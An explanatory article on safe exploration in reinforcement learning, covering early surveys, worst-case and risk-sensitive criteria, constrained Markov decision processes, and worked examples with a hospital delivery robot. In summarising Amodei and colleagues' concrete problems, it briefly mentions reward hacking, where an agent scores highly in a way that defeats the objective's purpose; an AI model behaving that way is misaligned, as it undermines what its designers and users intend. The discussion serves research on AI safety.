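# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: The Surveys and the Constrained Criterion

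## What is safe exploration in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most of a numerical reward. Safe exploration means avoiding or limiting harmful actions during that learning. This is difficult because the program starts without knowing what its actions lead to, and on a road, in a factory or in a power grid, some of the actions it might try would injure people or wreck equipment. Researchers have proposed many methods, and several surveys sort them into categories. One category, the constrained criterion, covers methods that seek the highest expected reward subject to a limit on some other expected quantity, such as damage.

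### The basic model

A robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward can use the main corridor, which takes ten steps and is full of people, or a service passage, which takes twenty and is empty. The agent is the part of the system that learns and decides. At each step it observes a state, such as the positions of the robot and the people nearby, and picks an action, such as moving one step north or waiting. It then receives a reward, here 100 points on arrival at the ward and nothing before that. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

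The agent tries to get a large return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ at 0.95, the 100 points are worth about 63 by the corridor and about 38 by the passage. Because chance affects every trip, methods normally maximise the expected return, the average over all the ways a trip could go. The corridor has a much higher expected return, and bumping into a patient lowers it only by wasting time.

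The mathematical model behind this is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that affects what happens next. For example, if people step out of a lift shortly after its bell rings, the state must record that the bell has rung. If the designer knew all the probabilities, a computer could work out the best policy without moving the robot. Reinforcement learning is used when they are unknown.

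### Why an agent has to explore, and why that is dangerous

The agent estimates from experience how much return each action brings in each state. Suppose the robot finds a door locked on its first trip through the service passage. If it always took the route that looked best so far, it would never go back and learn that the door is usually open. To find good actions, the agent has to explore, which means trying some actions that currently look bad.

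The simplest exploration method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that ten steps of the service passage run along the edge of a loading dock, and that at each step one of the robot's four possible moves takes it over the drop. With ε at 0.1, the random choice produces the fatal move with a probability of 2.5 percent per step, or about 22 percent over the ten steps. Because the random choice ignores the estimates, it is as likely to produce the fatal move on the thousandth trip as on the first. A designer can shrink ε over time, but that does not make the early trips safer.

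In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make this complaint about common exploration rules in general. They name epsilon-greedy and also R-max, which treats untried actions optimistically, so the robot would be drawn to an unvisited ledge until it had gone over it. They suspect that more sophisticated exploration could be even worse. A robot may well wander back after one random move towards the drop, but it won't if it has committed to exploring the loading dock for a whole trip.

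Removing random actions does not eliminate the risk of exploration. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out in its introduction that an agent that is unsure how its surroundings behave cannot be sure what any action will do, so every interaction is to some degree exploratory. For example, a robot that takes a corridor because it looks best is still finding out how quickly it can brake on a wet floor.

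Simple safeguards can prevent some dangers. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post about a set of test environments of that name, describes a factory robot arm that flails at random when it starts learning to assemble widgets. A barrier, or a switch that stops the arm whenever someone comes near, protects the workers. Similarly, Amodei and colleagues describe a hard-coded routine that takes over from a learning helicopter near the ground and gains altitude. Such safeguards work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways to list, so it needs some way to anticipate danger itself.

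An agent with no prior knowledge can learn that a ledge is dangerous only by going over it, but even a little prior knowledge can help an agent avoid such harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Almost any prior knowledge of tigers is enough to tell that the book is the safer choice. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats prior knowledge as crucial for foreseeing harm without first causing it, and draws that knowledge from older data or a simulator.

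### Cost, threshold and violation

The reward in the hospital example does not measure harm, so the designer also needs a cost function, a separate signal that measures harm or resource use at each step. If the cost is 1 whenever the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise, then without discounting, a policy's expected cost is the average number of contacts per trip. A policy that takes the corridor and makes one contact in every twenty trips has an expected cost of 0.05, while one that takes the empty passage has an expected cost of 0.

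The designer also sets a threshold, the highest acceptable expected cost. Suppose the hospital chooses 0.01, or one contact in a hundred trips. The corridor policy exceeds this by 0.04, an amount called its violation. The passage policy satisfies the constraint, so it is feasible and the better choice despite its lower return. Adding cost functions and thresholds to a Markov decision process gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the usual formal setting for this work.

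These numbers depend on two human judgements that no algorithm can correct. The first is that one contact in a hundred trips is tolerable, and the second is that brushing a sleeve and knocking over a patient both count as 1.

### Three demands that get confused

When people call a learning system safe, they may mean that it did no harm while learning, that it does no harm now that it has learned, or that its designers told it the right thing to do. A system can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

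Safety during training covers everything the robot does from its first trip onwards. Wendl and colleagues formally require the policy used in every training episode to keep its expected cost within the limit. The agent may deliver slowly for as long as it takes to improve, and the shortfall in return adds up in a running total called regret. They regard this difference, that poor performance is tolerable during learning but poor safety is not, as the crux of safe exploration.

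The safety of the final policy covers only how the robot behaves after training. If the robot hits someone on 200 of its first 1,000 trips and never again, its final policy is safe despite the 200 collisions during training. Training can also be safe when the final policy is not. If a minder grabs the robot before every contact, nobody is hurt during training, but the robot may learn nothing about people and start hitting them once the minder is gone.

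A single score cannot measure both. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend reporting how well the final policy does its task, whether it satisfies the constraints, and the average cost over all of training. They want the average to include all of the agent's actual experience, because separate test runs alone would not show the accidents that happen during training. Some earlier papers had compared methods by their learning curves, preferring methods whose curves had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit.

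Both of these demands take the cost function as given, whether or not it is the right one. A hospital robot that passes patients at full speed with two centimetres to spare has a cost of zero, during training and afterwards, so it satisfies its constraint, but no hospital would keep it. Ray and colleagues report the resulting objection that constraints only move the problem of alignment (getting a system to act as its users intend) from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that the methods used to learn rewards from human judgements can learn costs too, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward does. That is reasonable, but researchers still have to get the cost function right.

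The same caution applies to a claim by Wendl and colleagues that separating reward from cost prevents agents from earning high rewards through harmful behaviour. Separating them can do this only for harms that the cost function counts.

### What a simulator can take over

The obvious way to avoid the dangers of exploration is to explore in a simulator, where a robot can fall off the loading dock without doing any damage. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that most of the successes of reinforcement learning have come from training in simulation. If the simulated hospital behaves like the real one, harm during training is no longer a concern, and only the final policy and the objective are left to worry about. That condition is hard to meet, and Ray and colleagues expect it to fail especially where people are involved, since a good simulation of the corridor would have to simulate patients well.

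*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when the condition fails. The researchers trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, then ran them on the real machines, five times for the car and ten for the robot. The standard technique, domain randomisation, trains the policy across many simulated variants with different physical properties, in the hope that reality resembles one of them. Policies trained this way kept their cost within the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines.

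As and colleagues also explain why a simulator can underestimate the real cost. Averaging over many variants hides the bad ones, and every variant may be wrong in the same way. They prove that the real expected cost is at most the simulated one plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real movement in the situations the policy visits. That term contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 19 when γ is 0.95 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the total.

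Their own method raises the cost wherever the simulated variants predict different outcomes, which steers the policy away from situations that the simulator models poorly. With this change, the policies stayed within the limit on both machines. However, the agent may also avoid places that are safe but hard to simulate.

In the legged-robot experiment, moving from simulation to reality lowered the reward of both methods by a similar amount, so the reward alone would not have shown which policy broke the safety limit and which kept it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, makes the more general point that a policy can keep succeeding at its task on real hardware while the assumption that made it safe no longer holds.

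Sometimes training in a simulator is enough. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a policy for a four-rotor drone in one simulator and tested it without further training in a second, more detailed one. Over 100 flights, the average deepest intrusion into the space around obstacles rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. A safety margin of about ten centimetres around each obstacle would cover even the worst case. The physical drone flew ten of the test cases with no intrusions. This is encouraging, though ten clean flights are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in four.

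Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that an agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore cautiously in the real world, since some real exploration will probably always be necessary.

### Safe exploration as one of five "concrete problems"

That suggestion was part of a wider attempt to turn worries about AI accidents into research problems. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by what had gone wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or to reward hacking, where the agent scores highly in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Or the objective may be right but take too many resources to check often, which they call the problem of scalable oversight. Safe exploration belongs to a third group, in which the objective is correct but the learning process causes the problem. This group also includes distributional shift,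 where a system fails in conditions unlike those of its training. Their example of unsafe exploration is an office-cleaning robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping strategies.

Amodei and colleagues judged safe exploration to be arguably the most studied of the five problems, and described existing approaches only briefly. An agent can optimise a more cautious objective than expected return, learn from demonstrations, or stay in a region where even its worst action does limited harm. It can also check its actions against a trusted policy or ask a human, though humans may be too slow to answer all its questions. For more detail, they referred readers to Martin Pecka and Tomáš Svoboda's 2014 overview of safe exploration techniques and Javier García and Fernando Fernández's longer 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning.

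## How did the first surveys classify safe methods?

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by what the designer changes. Some methods change the optimisation criterion, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. For example, the hospital robot might lose points whenever its trips become unpredictable. Other methods keep expected return as the criterion and change the exploration process, which is how the agent picks actions while it learns. A nurse might steer the robot through its first week, for instance.

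Their definition of safe reinforcement learning covers safety during learning, during later use, or both. They acknowledge that most methods that change the criterion aim only for a safe final policy, which means that many of the surveyed methods do not explore safely.

### Planning for the worst outcome

Expected return is an average, so it doesn't show how much the return varies from one run to the next. The worst-case criterion instead uses the lowest return among all the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that could occur under a policy. The best policy is the one whose lowest return is highest.

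Matthias Heger's example from 1994, which García and Fernández reproduce, shows how this can reverse a choice between two policies.

| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The term 2γ is the same in every case, so the discount factor doesn't affect the choice. Policy π has an expected return one point higher than that of policy μ, but its worst return is 266 points lower. The worst return of μ equals its average, so its return never varies.

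The worst-case criterion does not take into account how likely the bad outcome is. Suppose that π has only two possible outcomes, leaving out the 2γ. If the return of 44 comes up in half of all runs, the good runs must return 578 for the average to be 311. If it comes up in one run in a hundred, the good runs must return about 313.7. Many people would avoid the first gamble and accept the second, or the reverse, but the worst-case criterion selects μ in both cases, and would do so even if the bad outcome came up once in a million runs.

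Heger also turned the criterion into a learning algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and moves it a little towards each new result. Heger's version uses the update

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the inner maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The estimate can fall but never rise, so a single unlucky result counts against an action for ever. Chris Gaskett tested this in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and random slips, and found the agent so pessimistic that its caution did more harm than good. He proposed a compromise that mixes the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights the agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it did sometimes reach its goal. Heger had a remedy of his own, which was to ignore any return whose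 probability fell below a chosen level.

The worst-case criterion can also protect against a wrong model, as in Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's 2005 work, one of the survey's examples. The designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, finds each policy's expected return under the least favourable member of the set, and picks the policy whose worst-case expected return is highest. Each expected return still averages over chance, so rare bad luck matters less than in Heger's version. If the designer knows only that the hospital robot's brakes slip on between 1 and 5 percent of stops, the robot should plan for slips on 5 percent of stops rather than on every stop.

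### Trading return against risk

Risk-sensitive criteria include a number β that sets how much the agent dislikes risk. A positive β means risk aversion, zero means indifference and a negative β means that the agent seeks risk. García and Fernández define β this way round, but the exponential formula they print has the opposite sign. With the sign corrected, the agent maximises

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)],

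where R is the return. The exponential grows quickly as R falls, so bad outcomes dominate the average. For small β the formula is approximately E(R) − (β/2) Var(R), the expected return minus a charge for its variance. Suppose a policy returns 50 or 70 with equal probability. Its expected return is 60 and its variance is 100, so with β at 0.02 it scores about 59. The agent would rather have a certain 59.5.

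Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this approach in 1972, and García and Fernández call it the most popular and best analysed kind of risk-sensitive control. It is awkward for reinforcement learning because the best action can depend on elapsed time as well as the state, and it does not fit easily into algorithms such as Q-learning, though Vivek Borkar derived a version of Q-learning for it in the early 2000s.

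A simpler family of methods maximises E(R) − βω, where ω is the designer's chosen measure of risk. Harry Markowitz used the variance of the return in his 1952 work on investment, and Makoto Sato and colleagues built a learning algorithm on the same idea fifty years later. Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki instead used the probability of ending in an error state, such as the bottom of the loading dock. They gave the agent a signal of 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. Since a run ends at its first error, the expected undiscounted sum of this signal is the probability of an error. However, García and Fernández point out that the agent must visit error states repeatedly to learn that probability from experience. A helicopter, for example, would have to crash many times to learn what to avoid.

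### Where variance and worst cases mislead

García and Fernández object to variance mainly because it is often a poor measure of danger. It counts an unusually good run as heavily as an unusually bad one, and it can understate the importance of very rare, very severe events. Another problem is that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance in a Markov decision process is NP-hard in general, as Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis showed, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works.

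Variance and the worst-case criterion both fail in an example by Geibel and Wysotzki. An agent moves around a grid that contains error states and two goals, one right beside an error state. With a probability of 0.21, it moves in a direction it did not choose. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing for entering an error state, which ends the run.

The worst possible return is 0 under every policy, so a careful policy and a reckless one score the same on the worst-case criterion. Their variance can also be the same. Without discounting, a policy that reaches a goal with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 whether the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time or 5 percent. Judged by variance, an agent that heads straight for the error states is therefore as steady as one that heads straight for the goals. A criterion that combines mean and variance would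 still favor the better of these two policies, but only because of the mean.

Variance has another weakness when the agent has to estimate it from data. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes that an unsafe action can show no variation in cost until its rare, high-cost outcome occurs. An action that causes a crash once in 1,000 tries has about a 90 percent chance of causing none in its first 100. The paper's algorithm therefore uses the observed variance to search for reward, but not to decide which actions are safe.

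### The constrained criterion and its place in the scheme

Under the constrained criterion, the agent maximises the expected return, E(R), subject to conditions of the form hᵢ ≤ αᵢ, where each hᵢ is a quantity that depends on the policy and αᵢ is its threshold. García and Fernández picture the policies that satisfy every condition as a smaller set inside the set of all policies. The agent looks for the highest expected return within the smaller set.

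They considered placing the constrained criterion among the methods that change only the exploration process, because the agent still maximises expected return. They decided that adding constraints changes the criterion enough for it to belong with the worst-case and risk-sensitive methods. That seems right, because a constraint changes which policy is best, whereas a nurse who steers the robot through its first week changes only how it gets to the best policy.

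The early work that they filed here varied a good deal in what it constrained:

- Geibel, in 2006, required the expected return to stay above a minimum, which suits a designer who has a decent policy already and wants to improve it without falling below a safety margin.
- Yoshinobu Kadota and colleagues, also in 2006, converted a problem of this kind into an unconstrained one by adding an extra variable for each constraint.
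- Dotan Di Castro and colleagues, in 2012, put a cap on the variance of the return and tested it on a choice of investments, one of which could default. The capped policy took less risk than the ordinary one and earned less.
- Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel required the agent to be able to get back to its starting state with a chosen probability.

A catch-all category, "other optimization criteria", contains measures from finance. One is the Sharpe ratio, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as expected profit divided by its standard deviation. When Di Castro and colleagues tested it on the same investments, the agent became so cautious that it almost never bought the asset that could default. García and Fernández take this as a reason not to use the ratio. Tetsuro Morimura and colleagues estimated the whole distribution of returns,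 from which a designer can compute almost any measure of risk, but their algorithm had only been shown to work on a problem with 14 states.

### The New York tax-collection system

One of the constrained methods in the survey was in daily use. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that decides how the New York State tax department should pursue people and businesses that owe it money. Each state in the model describes how far a case has got and what the taxpayer has done before. The actions include issuing a warrant and doing nothing, and the reward is the money collected. State law requires a warrant before the department can levy (seize) a debtor's assets. A warrant brings in no money by itself, so a system that maximised only immediate reward would never issue one. This system maximises long-term return,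 so it can credit the warrant with money from the levy that follows.

The constraints cover staff time, legal rules and limits on how often the department may take certain actions. In the standard constrained Markov decision process, a constraint limits the total cost over a whole trajectory, which here would mean the life of a case. But a tax office has a fixed number of staff each day, and cannot make up for using too much staff time this month by using less next year. Abe and colleagues therefore limited the expected cost of the actions across the whole population of taxpayers at each round of learning. This required them to assume that the mix of taxpayers stays roughly stable.

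In each round, the program divides taxpayers into segments and estimates how much each action is worth in each segment. It then assigns actions to segments to collect the most money within the limits. Each round uses the estimates from the previous one, so the program looks one step further ahead.

The system went live in December 2009. Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, report that collections rose by $83 million, or 8 percent, from 2009 to 2010 with the same resources. Collections usually rose by 2 to 4 percent a year, so the system might account for between half and three quarters of the increase. This estimate is uncertain because it compares one year with the next, and other things may have changed, including the economy.

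The example shows that constrained reinforcement learning can work on a large practical problem, but it provides little evidence about safe exploration. The program learned from historical records, so it did not need to try random actions on taxpayers, and its constraints covered budgets and procedure.

### Outside knowledge

The methods that change the exploration process mostly rely on outside knowledge. García and Fernández consider relying on such knowledge unavoidable in dangerous environments. They distinguish between knowledge the agent has at the start, demonstrations from which it derives a policy, and advice it receives while it learns.

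José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope used initial knowledge to win the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. Their method was an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a population of policies and keeps the best. The starting population included neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and the algorithm changed these networks only slightly. This reduces crashes but cannot rule them out, because later exploration may take the helicopter into states where its initial knowledge does not help.

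In Abbeel and Andrew Ng's apprenticeship learning, a teacher demonstrates by flying a helicopter while a computer records the states and actions. The computer uses the recording to learn a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, finds a good policy for that model, and then tests the policy on the real helicopter. Most of the trial and error happens in the model, where it is harmless. The result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and the agent has no data to guide it in states they didn't cover.

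A teacher who gives advice during learning can fill such gaps, but someone has to decide when the agent needs help. In Jeffery Clouse's 1997 method, the agent asks for help when its estimates for the best and worst actions are close together, on the theory that it does not know which to choose. This fails in mazes because a wrong turn usually adds only a few steps, so the true values are close together and the agent keeps asking even when it knows the way.

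García and Fernández's own method, presented in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), treats unfamiliar states as risky. The agent stores states that it has visited safely. If its current state is further than a set distance from all of them, the teacher acts. Otherwise the agent takes its own best action with a little random noise added. They tested the method on tasks where failure meant a car crash, a fallen pole, a helicopter crash or a bankrupt company. In the survey they admit that a fixed distance threshold may bring in the teacher too late, and they describe a later version in which the probability of taking advice rises gradually. They also admit that such methods detect immediate dangers but not distant ones.

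In other methods the teacher decides when to step in. For example, Vidal and colleagues gave a human observer a joystick with a button that punishes the robot and hands over control, so that the observer can move it somewhere better. García and Fernández note that people intervene inconsistently and may ignore a situation very like one in which they intervened earlier. Constant watching also takes a lot of the observer's time. Michael Rosenstein and Andrew Barto avoided a strict handover by using the action ka_E + (1 − k)a_T, which blends the agent's exploratory action a_E with the teacher's action a_T, where k is the agent's share of control.

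### Risk-directed exploration

The last category needs no teacher. The agent keeps a separate measure of risk and uses it to bias its choice of actions. Clement Gehring and Doina Precup's measure, controllability, is based on surprise. After each step the agent computes an error δ, the gap between the value it predicted and the value that the result now suggests. It updates the controllability C of the action by

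C ← C − α′(|δ| + C),

where α′ is a small step size. With repetition, C settles near minus the average size of the error, so actions with unpredictable results get low scores. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q + wC, where w sets the weight of caution. Gehring and Precup applied this successfully to helicopter hovering. But the agent has to learn C by experience, so it has little protection in its first trials, when it needs it most.

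### Fatal, critical and safe states

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, offer precise labels for danger. They call a transition, a single step from one state to the next, fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. They then label the states:

- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition from there on.
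- A state is critical if the agent can still escape, but at least one available action is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.
- Every other state is safe.

The labels matter because a supercritical state can look excellent. Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simulated gas turbine that hums dangerously at high power. The fuel level ranges from 0 to 1, and at each step the agent can raise it by 0.05, lower it by 0.05, or leave it unchanged. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, but never drops below a small minimum, so it grows whenever the fuel level is above 0.5. The reward increases with fuel and decreases with humming, and τ is −1.

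Suppose the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming at 4. The reward for arriving in this state is about 2.7, more than double the 1.166 that the best policy earns on average. But the agent can no longer avoid a negative reward. Even if it makes the best choice and starts cutting the fuel at once, the humming rises to 6.8 and then to 10.9, and the reward on the second step is about −2.0.

To avoid such states, the agent needs a safety function and a backup policy. Before each action, the safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the backup policy. The backup policy leads the system back to known, safe states. In a working plant, the existing controller may be able to serve as the backup policy. The agent explores in levels, first trying all the actions that look safe in its starting state, then all those that look safe in the states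 it has discovered, and so on.

Hans and colleagues ran this once with a simple hand-written backup policy and once with a policy learned from 324 recorded transitions. Both times, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition, and the resulting data were good enough for a standard learning algorithm to match the best possible average reward. However, the simulated turbine has just two state variables and no randomness, and García and Fernández consider it computationally infeasible to try every safe action in every state of a large problem.

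### Overlap between the branches

García and Fernández classify this method as teacher advice, with the backup policy as the teacher. But Hans and colleagues train their learned backup policy to maximise the lowest reward still to come, which is a worst-case criterion. The method therefore combines approaches from both branches of the taxonomy.

The survey describes its two categories as overlapping. Any change to the criterion also changes how the agent explores, so by the survey's account the exploration category strictly includes the criterion category. The survey sorts methods by where the designer intervened.

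García and Fernández also note that risk-directed exploration is close to the constrained criterion. If Gehring and Precup's agent had to keep controllability above a limit, it would be solving a constrained problem, but they say this would be a different algorithm with different results. A bonus for controllability makes risky actions less attractive, but a large enough reward can outweigh it, whereas a constraint must hold however large the reward is.

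In 2015, García and Fernández described combining the branches as among the most promising areas for future research. For example, an agent could ask a teacher for help in unfamiliar states, which would protect it from the start, while it learns Geibel and Wysotzki's error probability to detect dangers further ahead.

### Pecka and Svoboda's overview for robotics

A year earlier, in *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Pecka and Svoboda had asked the narrower question of how a robot can behave safely when asked to explore unknown states. Their 19-page overview draws on much of the same research as García and Fernández's 44-page survey, including work by Heger, Hans and colleagues, Geibel, and Moldovan and Abbeel.

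Pecka and Svoboda focus more on what "safe" should mean. They regard absolute safety as unachievable in a continuous and random world, so a designer must accept less. The work they draw on offers several options, such as labelling states by danger, requiring that the robot can always return, or limiting the probability of an error. The methods in García and Fernández's survey also pursue different kinds of safety and so lead to different safe policies, which makes it hard to design one test for all of them.

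The methods in Pecka and Svoboda's overview range from simple algorithms to sophisticated ones that use previous experience or predict future states. This gives a roboticist a sense of how complex each method is. García and Fernández's scheme better shows how a method changes the learning problem, and it puts the constrained criterion in its own category.

Pecka's later work with Svoboda would be hard to place in a single branch. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) trained a tracked rescue robot to climb over a wooden pallet. They rejected Moldovan and Abbeel's condition as too strict, because a robot often cannot return to where it started, or has no reason to. Instead, they required that a conservative simulator judge at least 80 percent of the sampled policies safe, which is a constraint on an expected quantity. The simulator also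 checks each policy before the real robot runs it, which changes how the robot explores.

Without the constraint, the learning algorithm found the fastest crossings, but the proportion of safe policies fell almost to zero because the robot hit the ground too hard. With the constraint, the proportion was much higher, though still below 80 percent most of the time. Pecka and colleagues argue that this did not endanger the robot, because the simulator rejects unsafe policies before they reach the robot. The algorithm just has to draw more policies before it finds a safe one.

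## What does the constrained criterion ask for?

García and Fernández's version of the constrained criterion does not specify what the constraint limits. Most later work limits an expected cost, which makes the problem precise enough to solve with standard mathematics.

In symbols, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has rewards r(s, a), a cost function c(s, a), a discount factor γ and a threshold d. It also needs a starting distribution ρ, which gives the probability that a run begins in each state. Every policy π then has an expected return and an expected cost:

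J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The constrained criterion is to maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. A problem with several cost functions has one such condition for each. Some papers instead use a second reward that must stay above a minimum, which is the same constraint with the sign reversed. The limit applies only to the final policy, not to the policies the agent tries while learning.

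*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits this framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman had already worked out much of the theory in papers such as *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, which showed that an optimal policy can be stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state, and that a linear programme can find it.

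### Why the usual planning method fails

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every starting state, but this is no longer true with a constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right gains one safety point. An agent that starts on the left can stay and get nothing, or move right, which earns a reward but loses a safety point. The average number of safety points must not fall below zero.

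If every run starts on the left, the agent is never allowed to move. If a quarter of runs start on the right, those runs gain 0.25 points on average, so the agent is allowed to move in a third of the others. The best behaviour on the left therefore depends on how often runs start somewhere else, because an expected cost is averaged over all runs and caution in some can offset risk in others.

Dynamic programming, the usual way to plan, finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that follow, regardless of how the agent got there. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that this principle does not hold in general under constraints.

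### The linear programme

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. To turn a CMDP into one, the designer stops treating the policy's action probabilities as the variables and uses its occupancy measure instead:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

Here x(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Multiplying each x(s, a) by the reward r(s, a) and summing gives (1 − γ)J(π), and doing the same with the costs gives (1 − γ)C(π). Since the rewards and costs are fixed numbers, both sums are linear in x.

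The factor is easy to leave out by mistake. Kushwaha and colleagues include it when they define x but omit it when they compare the sum of costs with d. Taken literally, their programme would allow twenty times the intended cost when γ is 0.95.

The variables cannot take just any values, because the agent has to get to a state before it can act there. Each state s therefore has a flow constraint:

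Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The left side is the total weight on the state. The right side adds the weight from runs that start there to the discounted weight that arrives from other states. For example, if γ is 0.95 and the hospital robot always starts at the pharmacy and never returns, the pharmacy has a weight of 0.05. If the robot always goes next to a junction that it passes only once, the junction has a weight of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475.

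The full programme is to maximise Σ x(s, a)r(s, a) subject to the flow constraints, x(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ x(s, a)c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d. Any x that meets the flow constraints corresponds to some stationary policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total weight on s.

The change of variables matters because return is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose the robot earns 10 points only if it turns right at two junctions in a row, and reaches the second junction only by turning right at the first. One policy always turns right and earns 10, and another always turns left and earns nothing. If we average their action probabilities, the robot turns right half the time at each junction and earns 2.5 points on average. If we average their occupancy measures, the robot turns right half the time at the first junction but always at the second, because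 only the policy that turns right reaches it. It then earns 5 points on average, halfway between the returns of the two policies.

Computers can solve linear programmes efficiently, but this one needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every pair of state and action. It is a practical method for small, known problems. For larger ones, it is mainly useful for proving properties of the solution.

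### Two routes

Suppose the hospital robot makes one decision per trip. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but disturbs resting patients, which has a cost of 1. The slow route earns 4 and has a cost of 0. The hospital sets the threshold at 0.3.

If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p, and its expected cost is p. The reward rises with p, so the best policy makes p as large as the constraint allows, which is 0.3, and has an expected reward of 5.8. Without randomness, the robot would have to take the slow route every time, for a reward of 4.

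A designer might try to get the same behaviour by subtracting a penalty λ for each unit of cost. The fast route then scores 10 − λ and the slow route still scores 4.

| Penalty | Fast route scores | Slow route scores | Best choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Always fast | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | Any mixture | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | Always slow | 0 |

Below 6 the robot breaks the constraint on every trip, and above 6 it gives up reward that the constraint would have allowed. At exactly 6 the routes are equally good, so every policy is optimal, including the 30 percent policy.

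Kushwaha and colleagues associate random policies with problems that have multiple constraints, but this example has only one constraint and still needs a random policy. The amount of randomness needed is limited. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz, proves that if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy, which uses one action in each state. In a finite problem, this follows from the linear programme, which has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than flow and cost constraints. The two-route problem has one state and one cost constraint, so the robot needs at most two actions.

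Designers may still want a deterministic policy, since, as Szepesvári points out, it is hard to explain a system that chooses actions at random or to hold anyone accountable for it. But requiring determinism makes the problem much harder, because even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard. The proof turns a map of N cities into a CMDP in which the agent earns a point each time it leaves its home city. The constraints require the agent's return to equal that of an agent that gets home every N steps. A deterministic policy can achieve this only by visiting every city once per tour, and deciding whether such a tour exists is known to be NP-hard.

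### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The penalty approach has a formal version. The Lagrangian combines the return and the constraint in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is at least 0. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, because the term λd does not depend on the policy. The maximum is called the dual function, g(λ).

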